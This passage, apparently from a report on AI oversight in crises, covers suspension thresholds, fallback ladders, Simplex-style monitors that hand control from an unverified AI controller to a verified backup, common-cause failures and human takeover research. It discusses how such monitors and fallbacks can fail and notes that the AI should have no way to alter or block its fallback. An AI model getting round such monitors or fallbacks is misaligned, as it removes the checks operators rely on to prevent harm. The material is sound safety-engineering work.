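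Very low thresholds are also hard to check. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who treats releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. A clean result then needs at least 915 tests if the harm to be ruled out occurs once in 100 tries, 9,204 if it occurs once in 1,000, and 92,097 if it occurs once in 10,000. Few operators will have that many tests in a crisis.

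A stricter limit does not always produce a safer system. Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of tightening the constraints on a navigation task crowded with hazards. The robots' performance fell towards zero, while the safety penalty in the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130. On two simulated walking and running tasks, several methods brought the worst runs within the limit and kept performance high. The researchers suggest that this is possible where runs that are both safe and productive are already common. Where such runs are rare, a regulator who demands that the worst runs be safer may get an AI that is useless and still dangerous.

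### Graduated thresholds

A rule can include a stage between full automation and suspension. In the earlier example, where L = 100 and the fallback has a loss of 2 per decision, the operator could add a middle option in which a person approves the riskiest actions. If approval adds a loss of 0.5 per decision and halves the failure rate, the expected loss is 0.5 + 50p, compared with 100p for the AI alone. The operator should then require approval when p passes 1% and suspend the AI only when p passes 3%. Without the middle option, the operator would make no change until p passed 2%, and would then suspend the AI.

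The best evidence on graduated thresholds comes from one city's pandemic restrictions. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that Austin, Texas, had used since May 2020. In the version the researchers analysed, three successively stricter stages began when average daily Covid hospital admissions over a week exceeded 10, 20 and 120. They chose these numbers to keep restrictions as light as possible while giving at least a 95% chance that intensive care would not run out of beds. They then compared several rules in 300 simulated years each.

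| Rule | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance that intensive care runs out of beds |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, optimised | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, optimised | 65 | 1.7% |
| Thresholds based on France's | 39 | 38.0% |
| Thresholds based on Harvard's | 42 | 0.0% |

Adding intermediate stages cut the time under the harshest restrictions from 65 days to 14 but raised the risk by one percentage point. Stages alone did not guarantee a good result. The French rule also had four levels, but it often reacted too late because it relied on the share of intensive care beds already taken. Yang and colleagues found that new admissions gave the clearest early signal. All these figures come from a model of Austin, so they are weak evidence of how well the French rule worked in France.

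### When to switch back on

The hypothetical water plant suspends its AI at 400 units of cloudiness but resumes only below 200. The simplest way to choose such a gap is to count the cost of each switch. Suppose switching in either direction costs 50, and the operator expects the new arrangement to last for 100 decisions. With F = 2 and L = 100, suspension is worthwhile only if it saves more than 50 over those decisions, which requires p above 2.5%. Resumption is worthwhile only if p is below 1.5%. Between those values, the operator should keep the current arrangement. The gap widens as the switching cost rises and narrows as the new arrangement is expected to last for more decisions.

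Engineers also build robots with a gap between the thresholds for suspending and restoring a controller. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, pairs a fast but untrusted controller with a slower one that designers have shown to be safe. The software checks a drone's state at regular intervals. If some possible control action could take the drone out of its safe region within the next two intervals, the safe controller takes over. The fast controller resumes only when the drone is well inside that region, where none of its actions could take the drone out within two intervals. The framework comes with a proof that the drone stays safe if the safe controller and the two regions meet certain conditions. A narrow gap allows more use of the fast controller but can make the drone switch back and forth between controllers, so the programmer has to weigh one against the other.

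Another method is to hold the fallback for a minimum time. *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (2022) reports a simulation in which a system kept oscillating around the threshold when it held its fallback for one step, but settled after a single switch when it held the fallback for 30 steps. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) proves that a robot can wait until its risk reading has stayed acceptable for a set number of seconds before resuming, and still be guaranteed to finish its task. The Austin model kept every stage in force for at least 14 days. The drawback of a long hold is that the operator bears the burden of the fallback throughout, and that burden may be greatest in a crisis.

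Suspending the AI also removes evidence the operator needs to decide when to resume. If the AI makes no decisions, the operator can't observe its mistakes and so can't tell whether p has fallen. This is why the water plant kept the controller's advice on the screen and compared it with the laboratory's doses.

### Two proposals for joining the parts

Dai and colleagues want every warning signal tied to an action and a responsible person. In their scheme, the signals include how close the system is to its safety limits, how often it hits a constraint, whether queues are becoming unstable and how many near misses occur. When a signal crosses a hard threshold, the system loses some of its permitted actions. If the breach persists, it reverts to a conservative policy. If the high risk continues, a person must authorise each action before the system commits to it. The operator records the state,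 trigger, action and reason every time.

The paper's worked example is a supply chain run by AI agents. The monitor checks for late deliveries, factories at full capacity, and orders that swing more than customer demand does. Breaching a threshold makes the agents fall back on a standard stocking formula that tops up inventory to a fixed level. If breaches persist, a person steps in under a table of authority written beforehand.

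Dai and colleagues present this as a design and have not tested the loop. They give no numbers for its thresholds, but say the thresholds should balance missed problems, false alarms, slow detection and the workload of human reviewers. They also recommend publishing normal and worst-case performance together, so that managers and regulators can see how much they are giving up for caution. One weakness is that human authorisation comes last, after the trouble has gone on for some time, when the people concerned may have the least time to spare. Wang and Rachev's capacity limit applies here, and an operator would need to check the staffing of that last step before relying on it.

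Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, start from the expected loss and divide it into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given a failure, at automation level A) × average severity of the harm.

The middle factor is the useful addition, and under their assumptions it equals the probability that a faulty output takes effect before anyone stops it. An operator can therefore reduce the loss by detecting faults faster or adding an approval step, even if the AI fails just as often.

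The automation level A is the highest of three scores, each from 0 to 1: how much the system decides alone, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they detect its failures. Using the highest score follows the principle that a system is only as safe as its weakest point. A system that needs human approval (0.5) and is easy to override (0.1), but whose failures take days to notice (0.9), scores 0.9. An average would give 0.5 and hide the slow detection. The drawback is that A ignores improvements on the other two counts, so any system that decides alone scores 1, however good its kill switch is.

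Srivastava and Sah prove the formula from stated assumptions, but their numbers are illustrations. In one example, a lender's AI makes 1,000 credit decisions a month and fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of failures take effect, the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. If human review cuts that share to 15%, the lender loses $225,000. The $1,050,000 saved far exceeds the assumed $100,000 cost of review. This result depends on the assumption that reviewers catch 85% of failures, and they might catch far fewer during a crisis.

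Their other example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Srivastava and Sah give the firm an automation score of about 0.9, although they describe its order execution as fully autonomous, which scores 1 under their own rule. They then lower the score to 0.3 to estimate the effect of adding a kill switch and human approval of unusual orders, but an approval step alone scores 0.5. They also infer a 98% chance of failure from this one loss, but a single event can't support such an estimate. They say that testing the framework properly would require more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with low automation, and they leave that to future work.

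### Fixed limits or human discretion

Each of these rules leaves open whether a fixed number should trigger the suspension or a person should decide. If the number is published, hospitals, suppliers and the public can prepare for a suspension, and operators can rehearse the switch. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, it relied on a judgement that they posed "an imminent hazard", so the company had no number to plan around.

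A fixed limit also allows a faster response. Knight Capital's staff took 45 minutes to stop its software, while an automatic limit on losses could have stopped it within seconds. Even when people have hours or days to decide, a fixed limit can save time, as it might have done with Michigan's sepsis alerts.

But a company that knows the limit can manage its figures to stay below it, by classifying incidents as minor or by handing borderline cases to staff just before they count as failures. Yang and colleagues rejected confirmed Covid cases as a trigger because the count depended heavily on how much testing took place. A city could have stayed under a limit on cases by testing less. Hospital admissions are harder to manipulate. Letting officials use their judgment makes such gaming less useful, but it invites lobbying, and an official who expects blame for a false alarm may wait too long.

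Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Austin's relied on an estimate of 331 intensive care beds for Covid patients and on the share of hospitalized Covid patients who needed one. That share fell from about 45% in March 2020 to 30% in August, so somebody had to keep recalculating the thresholds. Fixed thresholds also miss problems that nobody foresaw, such as the one Michigan's nurses noticed.

The hypothetical water plant combines the two approaches. Its limit suspends the AI automatically, and its staff may suspend the AI earlier but not keep it running past the limit. This favours suspension, which makes sense as long as the dosing table is a sound fallback. Where the fallback may be worse than the AI, somebody also needs the power to keep the AI running past its limit. A company losing money during a suspension would be tempted to use that power too freely, so each use should require a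 written reason and expire within hours unless someone outside the operating team renews it.

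## Fallback states and backup controllers

Whether a numerical threshold or a person triggers the suspension, something else must take over the AI's work, or the work must stop. Before suspending the AI, an operator can limit it in several ways.

### The ladder of fallback actions

Each step on the ladder takes more away from the AI than the one before. At the hypothetical water plant, the steps might look like this:

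| Action | At the water plant | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the permitted actions | The controller may change the dose by at most 5% an hour | The right dose is outside the limits |
| Slow down | The plant treats less water per hour, so a wrong dose spoils less of it | The town needs the full flow |
| Switch to a conservative policy | The controller adds a safety margin to every dose | The controller has misjudged the water by more than the margin |
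| Switch to a simpler controller | The dosing table sets the dose | The table does not cover water this dirty |
| Ask a person | An operator approves or sets each dose | The operator is busy with flooded pumps |
| Stop | The plant closes its intake and supplies the town from a storage tank | The tank runs dry |

The AI still chooses the dose in the first three steps. These steps limit the harm from each mistake, so they suit an AI that has become somewhat less reliable. If an attacker may have corrupted the controller, the plant should switch straight to the dosing table. The choice also depends on the time available, since an operator who needs ten minutes to reach the controls can't prevent a tank from overflowing in two.

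In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) added staged speed limits to a rover that a neural network drives along corridors. The rover can travel at about 3 metres per second. As it approaches an obstacle, a separate program limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops it. A person must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

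Dai and colleagues describe fallback as "a designed operating regime, not an improvised human response". The operator has to build, staff and test every step before the crisis. For example, a dosing table that nobody has used for six years may list a chemical the plant no longer buys.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

Of the possible fallbacks, engineers have worked out the switch to a simpler controller in the most detail. They call the design Simplex or, in aviation, runtime assurance. Like the SOTER framework for drones, it pairs an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified, and a monitor switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again.

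The design works in a loop, often many times a second:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still recover from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. The advanced controller regains control once the system is well inside the safe region.

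Suppose an AI is driving a car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the simple controller can only brake. The brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, after a delay of 0.5 seconds. For speed v, delay τ and braking a, the stopping distance is

d = vτ + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres.

The monitor must therefore switch before the free distance ahead falls below 30 metres. At 29 metres, even a verified brake controller will hit the obstacle. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch at 31.5 metres.

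The formula also shows why slowing down is a useful early step. At 10 metres per second, the car needs only 15 metres to stop. If a wet road halves the braking, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 52.5 metres, and a monitor still set for 30 metres would switch much too late. A crisis can invalidate the assumptions built into the monitor as well as the AI's training data.

In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) proposed Simplex to let factories try new control software with a trusted controller ready to take over. Factories were keeping outdated software because a faulty update could halt production. In a demonstration, audience members could put any bugs they liked into a program that balanced an upright pendulum, and this did not worsen control of the pendulum.

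*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. The normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions the secondary one could handle.

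Sha also applies the idea to software that doesn't control a machine. Suppose a company has a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow, verified one. A checker tests whether the fast program's list is in order, and the slow program sorts the list again if the result is wrong or late. This works because checking a list is easier than sorting it. Hospitals have no equally quick way to check a sepsis alert, so the design is much harder to apply to those alerts.

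ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is the aviation standard for this design. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving in advance that a complex function is safe. The AI can then be software that could not pass traditional certification, but the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must be as reliable as a safety assessment requires. The standard was written with drones in mind, and it allows a person to act as the recovery function. In the braking example, the delay would then include the time that person needs to take control, and a delay of five seconds would raise the stopping distance from 30 metres to 97.5 metres.

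### Tests with learned controllers

The best recent evidence on when to switch comes from Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while the researchers injected steering faults. In 4,000 simulated runs, a monitor that looked 0.05 seconds ahead always kept the robot within the limit. Those simulations used the same equations as the safety proof. The physical robot gave very different results:

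| How far ahead the monitor looked | Times the backup took over | Times the robot broke the limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Looking further ahead compensated for these effects, but it also made the monitor intervene earlier, which leaves the advanced controller less freedom.

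Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network drive the robot, after training it to imitate a human driver. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in three runs on an urban track. The backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. These results are encouraging, but three runs on one track can't show how well the monitor would work on ice or with a failed sensor.

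A backup can also cause accidents. *Aero-VPA* (2026) tested a safety shield around a learned controller that flew a drone among trees. The drone crashed in 27 of 36 missions without the shield, 11 with the first version and 9 with the second. The researchers could measure the direction of travel in eight of the first version's collisions, and in all eight the drone was moving somewhere its camera could not see. The second version cut such collisions to two. Since the researchers developed the shield on these missions, it might do worse in a new forest.

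The choice of fallback action can affect both safety and task completion. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that could cause a short circuit by carrying a metal object too close to both terminals of a battery. When a safety monitor rejected a movement, the arm could freeze, retreat or make a smaller correction. Freezing lowered the task completion rate by about 30 percentage points compared with retreating, and was no safer. Smaller corrections were substantially more dangerous than retreating. The shape of the forbidden zone made little difference once the researchers had tuned its size.

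Some systems blend the two controllers instead of switching between them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that combines the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The value of λ is 0 in normal flight and rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. The team tested the system in 14 scenarios over five flights of a modified F-16. A human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and permitted airspace, and the system kept the aircraft within all of them. Blending is smoother than switching controllers, but Jäger and colleagues warn that it is harder to prove safe because the two commands can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, an even blend of the two leads straight into the tree.

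Those flights tested the system on a human pilot, but AI has also flown the same aircraft. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) reports that AI agents used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target in April 2026. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, the aircraft kept its older safety system, which monitors more than 200 limits, when engineers installed machine learning models.

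### When stopping is safe

A fail-safe system becomes safe when it stops. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, at least in a reduced form, because stopping is dangerous. The distinction determines whether an operator can rely on an off switch or needs a working backup. Sha and colleagues included a safety controller in Simplex specifically for machinery that is not fail-safe.

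Chemical plants provide the standard example of fail-safe design. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic unit and valves, separate from the controls that run the process. If the temperature in a reactor passes a limit, the system closes the feed valve, whatever the main controller commands. Engineers often use a valve that air pressure or electricity holds open against a spring, so a loss of power also stops the feed. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum argue for this separation because it makes the software simpler. Under this arrangement, an AI could run the process but could not overrule the shutdown.

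Even so, stopping the feed does not always make the whole plant safe. Chemicals already in the reactor may go on producing heat, so the cooling must keep running. Similarly, closing the water plant's intake is safe only while the storage tank has water.

An electricity grid is fail-operational. Supply and demand must match from moment to moment, and when a large power station fails, the frequency of the current begins to fall. If it falls too far, other power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. Just after the loss, the frequency falls at a rate of approximately

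f₀ × ΔP/(2H),

where f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the missing share of the power. H measures the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines, expressed as the number of seconds for which it could supply their full rated output.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds loses 20% of its power. The frequency falls at 50 × 0.2/8 = 1.25 Hz per second. Without correction, it reaches 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds and 47.5 Hz in two seconds. An operator would barely have time to read the alarm, so automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies until demand matches the remaining supply (load-shedding). Sharma and Pursiainen would leave this kind of task fully automated.

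The relays can be much simpler than the AI that balances the grid in normal times. Each one measures the local frequency and acts without waiting for a control room. But a relay can make matters worse if it cuts off a district whose solar panels are producing more power than the district uses. The operator therefore has to update the relay settings as the grid changes.

Aircraft in flight are also fail-operational, and some economists say that financial AI can't simply be switched off either.

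### The minimal risk condition for driverless vehicles

A driverless car falls between these two types. It can stop, but it may stop somewhere dangerous. Its safe state, called the minimal risk condition, may leave some risk, but only an acceptable amount.

Stopping in a traffic lane may fail that test. Suppose a car stops on a freeway just beyond a bend, and a driver behind it is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows by 6 metres per second each second, they will travel 45 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, a total of 120 metres. If the bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 100 metres away, braking alone will not prevent a crash. A car stopped in a lane can also block an ambulance, or leave its passengers in a tunnel or on a railway crossing.

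Pulling over is usually safer, but it requires more of the car to keep working. A car that brakes gently from 30 metres per second, slowing by 2 metres per second each second, takes 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. Its steering, brakes and some of its sensors have to work throughout, and it has to find a gap in the traffic. The car therefore needs a fail-operational backup to reach its safe state.

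If the fault has disabled the steering, stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on may be the best option left. Whether a stop counts as a minimal risk condition therefore depends on the location, the traffic and which parts of the car still work. It also depends on how many cars stop at once, as the stalled robotaxis in Wuhan showed. A rule that only requires a car to "stop safely" leaves the manufacturer to judge all of this.

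### Shared causes of failure

A backup adds little protection if the event that disables the AI also disables the backup. Suppose that the AI and its fallback each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is then

0.1% + (0.9%)² ≈ 0.108%,

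which is almost 11 times as high. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of failures with a common cause. Beta is likely to be higher in a crisis, because a flood or a blackout affects everything in the same place.

Shared power is the most obvious way for a main system and its backup to fail together. When an earthquake cut the outside electricity supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the reactors shut down automatically but still needed cooling. The diesel generators started as planned, but the tsunami then flooded most of the equipment that supplied the backup power. A shared network creates the same weakness. For example, a driverless car whose fallback is a remote helper may be unable to reach one if a blackout has taken down the mobile network.

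Shared data are easier to overlook. In the rover that Nesti and colleagues built, the safety program doesn't use the camera, but it gets distances from the same lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers) as the neural network, so one wrong reading could cause errors in both. Cao and colleagues found that an error in the estimated size of the metal object did more harm than larger independent errors in the positions of the two terminals. The wrong size distorts the robot's distance from both terminals at once.

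An AI system and its fallback can share a design mistake if they come from the same vendor. In 1995, Sha and colleagues warned that running copies of a program on several computers does not protect against an error in the program. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the warning to systems that learn from data and recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors. Even different programs can depend on the same supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and an organisation that ran the company's software on both its main and backup machines could have lost both.

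An independent fallback would need its own power supply and at least one source of data that the AI does not use. It should also work without the AI's network connection. Preferably, a different team would build it with a different method.

The AI must also have no way to alter the fallback or block its commands. In Simplex, Sha and colleagues route the application's outside communications through the safety unit, which can cut the application off. Nesti and colleagues put the neural network and the safety program in isolated parts of one computer and give the safety program no internet access. These measures protect the safety program from an attack on the neural network's software, but a computer failure would still stop both. Ancel et al. (2024) flight-tested drones with a safety system that runs independently of the autopilot.

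A backup controller can rarely be completely independent of the AI. In a car, for example, both must use the same wheels, so the shared parts have to be especially reliable. Separating the two also takes money and effort. Nesti and colleagues had to divide the rover's ports and processors between the two programs, which made the system harder to design and test.

An operator can look for hidden connections by cutting off each shared resource in an exercise. The water plant could disconnect its mains power, network and the AI vendor's service in turn while staff dose by the table. The AI and the table both depend on the cloudiness sensor, which mud could clog in a flood, so staff should also practise taking samples by hand. If the only road to the laboratory floods, they will need a testing kit at the plant.

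## Handing control to people

Many fallbacks depend on a person taking over. When the water plant suspends its AI, for example, an operator sets the dose by hand. The person taking over needs time to do so and may not have enough in a crisis.

A handover has four steps. An alert reaches the person, who then has to understand the situation, decide what to do and act. The action also takes time to work, so the handover succeeds only if

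alert + understanding + decision + action + time to take effect < time until harm.

Suppose the AI at the hypothetical water plant starts adding too little coagulant, and dirty water will reach the town in 40 minutes. The operator notices the alarm after 2 minutes, spends 15 minutes testing a sample, 5 choosing a new dose and 3 setting it. The new dose takes another 10 minutes to clear the water, for a total of 35. If the operator is out at a flooded pump and doesn't notice the alarm for 10 minutes, the total rises to 43 minutes, which is too late.

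Understanding is the longest step in this example. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. An operator who has been dosing by hand for the past hour already has it, while one who has been busy elsewhere must build it after the alarm.

### Takeover times in automated driving

Much of the measured evidence on handovers comes from cars. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars with driver assistance that controls speed and steering while the driver supervises. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after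 the handover than in the five seconds before. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

The danger can keep growing because braking takes time to build up. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. For a gap s and closing speed c, it keeps falling until the car slows, relative to the one ahead, by more than

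c²/s = 10²/30 ≈ 3.3 metres per second every second.

A driver who has only started to press the pedal is not yet braking that hard.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started braking or steering before the assistance disengaged, so they had probably already noticed the problem. A driver who was watching a film would start later. The car may also never alert the driver. In 97 of the 323 cases of rapid closing that the researchers reviewed, the video showed a vehicle that was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. The recordings can't show whether the car's own system missed it too.

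In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car asked 38 drivers to take control, either because a pedestrian had walked into the road or because a crashed car was blocking a lane. Some drives included a conversation or a memory exercise beforehand. Measured from when they first used the pedals or the wheel, drivers took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 6.5 seconds less to deal with the crashed car. The conversation and the exercise made no significant difference to these times. But the times exclude any earlier delay in noticing the request or understanding the scene.

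*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines that delay, called takeover time, as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 82 metres in the overall average time and nearly 600 metres in the longest study average.

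Some drivers also take much longer than average to take over, and one experiment on non-urgent takeovers recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A manufacturer that allows just enough time for the average driver will therefore leave many people too little. But if the request comes very early, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver needs and add a margin. They present this as a promising idea that still needs research.

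### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why reliable automation makes takeovers harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including taking over when the automation fails. Operators therefore have to handle the hardest cases with little practice.

Watching the automation does not keep an operator ready to take over. Bainbridge pointed to research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An operator also can't get a feel for an industrial process at a glance. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. An operator who takes the controls after an alarm has to act without that preparation.

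A more reliable AI can make this problem worse because its operators get less practice at taking over. An operator whose AI controller fails once a month gets twelve real takeovers a year, but if it fails once in ten years, many operators will never have handled one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operator training.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report on the Accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

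The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, and the captain had gone to rest. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings began to disagree. The autopilot and the system that controlled engine thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched from normal law to alternate law. Under normal law, computers prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall and lose much of their lift, but alternate law lacks this protection.

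The alert worked, and one of the two co-pilots took control within seconds. But he pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The captain returned half a minute later and could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

The handover failed at the second step. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The warning then became misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid. Lowering the nose, the right response, could start it again. The crew also did not connect what they saw with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was based on holding a set pitch and thrust. The BEA found that the co-pilots had no high-altitude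 training in that procedure or in flying by hand.

It was reasonable for the autopilot to disconnect when it had no reliable airspeed. But the same fault also took away the pilots' speed readings and their protection against a stall, just when they had to take over. Other crews had met this fault and landed safely, so we can't infer from the accident how often such handovers fail. The ice blocked the probes for only about a minute, which shows that a short fault can cause an emergency that outlasts it.

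### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

In many workplaces the AI only advises, and a person can override it. That person may show automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. They may also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject advice that deserves trust.

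Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured automation bias and the rejection of correct advice. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public in nine countries to identify a military target. Each person then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 3.9% among the cadets and 9.0% among the public. People rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice, so training that only makes them more suspicious of AI could increase their errors.

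Military training may explain the cadets' lower rate, but the researchers did not assign that training at random, and a survey can't reproduce the stress of combat. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of aversion under such stress. They say that the crew rejected the output of the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

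Time pressure can make automation bias more harmful without making it more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to a wrong answer. The time limit did not raise that rate, but under it the wrong answers were further from the truth.

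When a reliable AI starts to fail, the people using it may make far more errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

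The order of events resembles a crisis in which conditions change after staff have learned to trust an AI over years of normal work. However, the researchers invented the suggestions, so these figures do not describe any AI in use.

Other results vary with the people and the task. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot experiment in which the participants, mostly nurses, said they trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. It contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI. There is less evidence from real crises. In *Rethinking Business Continuity*, lo Conte, Sancetta and Antonini (2025) concluded from interviews at ten Italian firms that firms coped better when managers questioned the AI's advice, but did not count overrides or compare their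 results.

Explaining an AI's reasons to people does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training people on cases where the AI is known to be wrong. It also recommends ensuring that overriding the AI does not harm anyone's career, as it might if a manager judges staff by how many cases they complete.

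The order in which people see information may also matter. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did, and more under time pressure. The water plant, which keeps the AI's advice on the screen after suspending it, could therefore hide the advice until the operator has entered a dose, so that the operator's judgement remains an independent check.

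### When requests outnumber the operators

Operators who handle single requests well may still fall behind when many arrive at once. Suppose 40 operators supervise an automated fleet and each can clear two requests for help a minute, for a total of 80. If a crisis brings 120 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute and reaches 1,200 after half an hour. A new request then waits 1,200/80 = 15 minutes.

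In general, if n operators each clear μ requests a minute and λ arrive, then after t minutes of overload

backlog = (λ − nμ)t and wait = backlog/(nμ).

The wait comes before anyone has even looked at the problem, so it adds to the alert step of the handover. The table shows how the result changes with the staff and the work:

| Case | Cleared per minute | Arriving per minute | Backlog after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
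|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80 | 120 | 1,200 | 15 minutes |
| Each request takes 45 seconds instead of 30 | 53 | 120 | 2,000 | 37.5 minutes |
| 10 reserve operators from the start | 100 | 120 | 600 | 6 minutes |
| 20 reserve operators after 10 minutes | 80, then 120 | 120 | 400 | 3.3 minutes |
| A quarter fewer requests | 80 | 90 | 300 | 3.8 minutes |

The danger in the second row is realistic, because requests in a crisis are likely to be harder as well as more numerous. If each request takes 50% longer to handle, the wait more than doubles.

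Reserve staff help most when they arrive early. Twenty extra operators who start after 10 minutes stop the backlog at 400, but if they start after 30 minutes, they stop it at 1,200. Neither start time lets them reduce it. Calling in reserves from home may take longer than the crisis lasts, so some of them need to be in the building or on other work they can drop.

Taking urgent requests first protects them but doesn't reduce the total work. If 12 of the 120 requests each minute are urgent and the operators take those first, the urgent ones hardly wait, but after half an hour a new non-urgent request waits about 18 minutes instead of 15. This works only if the system can tell which requests are urgent, which may be difficult because a car blocking an ambulance may send the same message as a car waiting at an empty junction.

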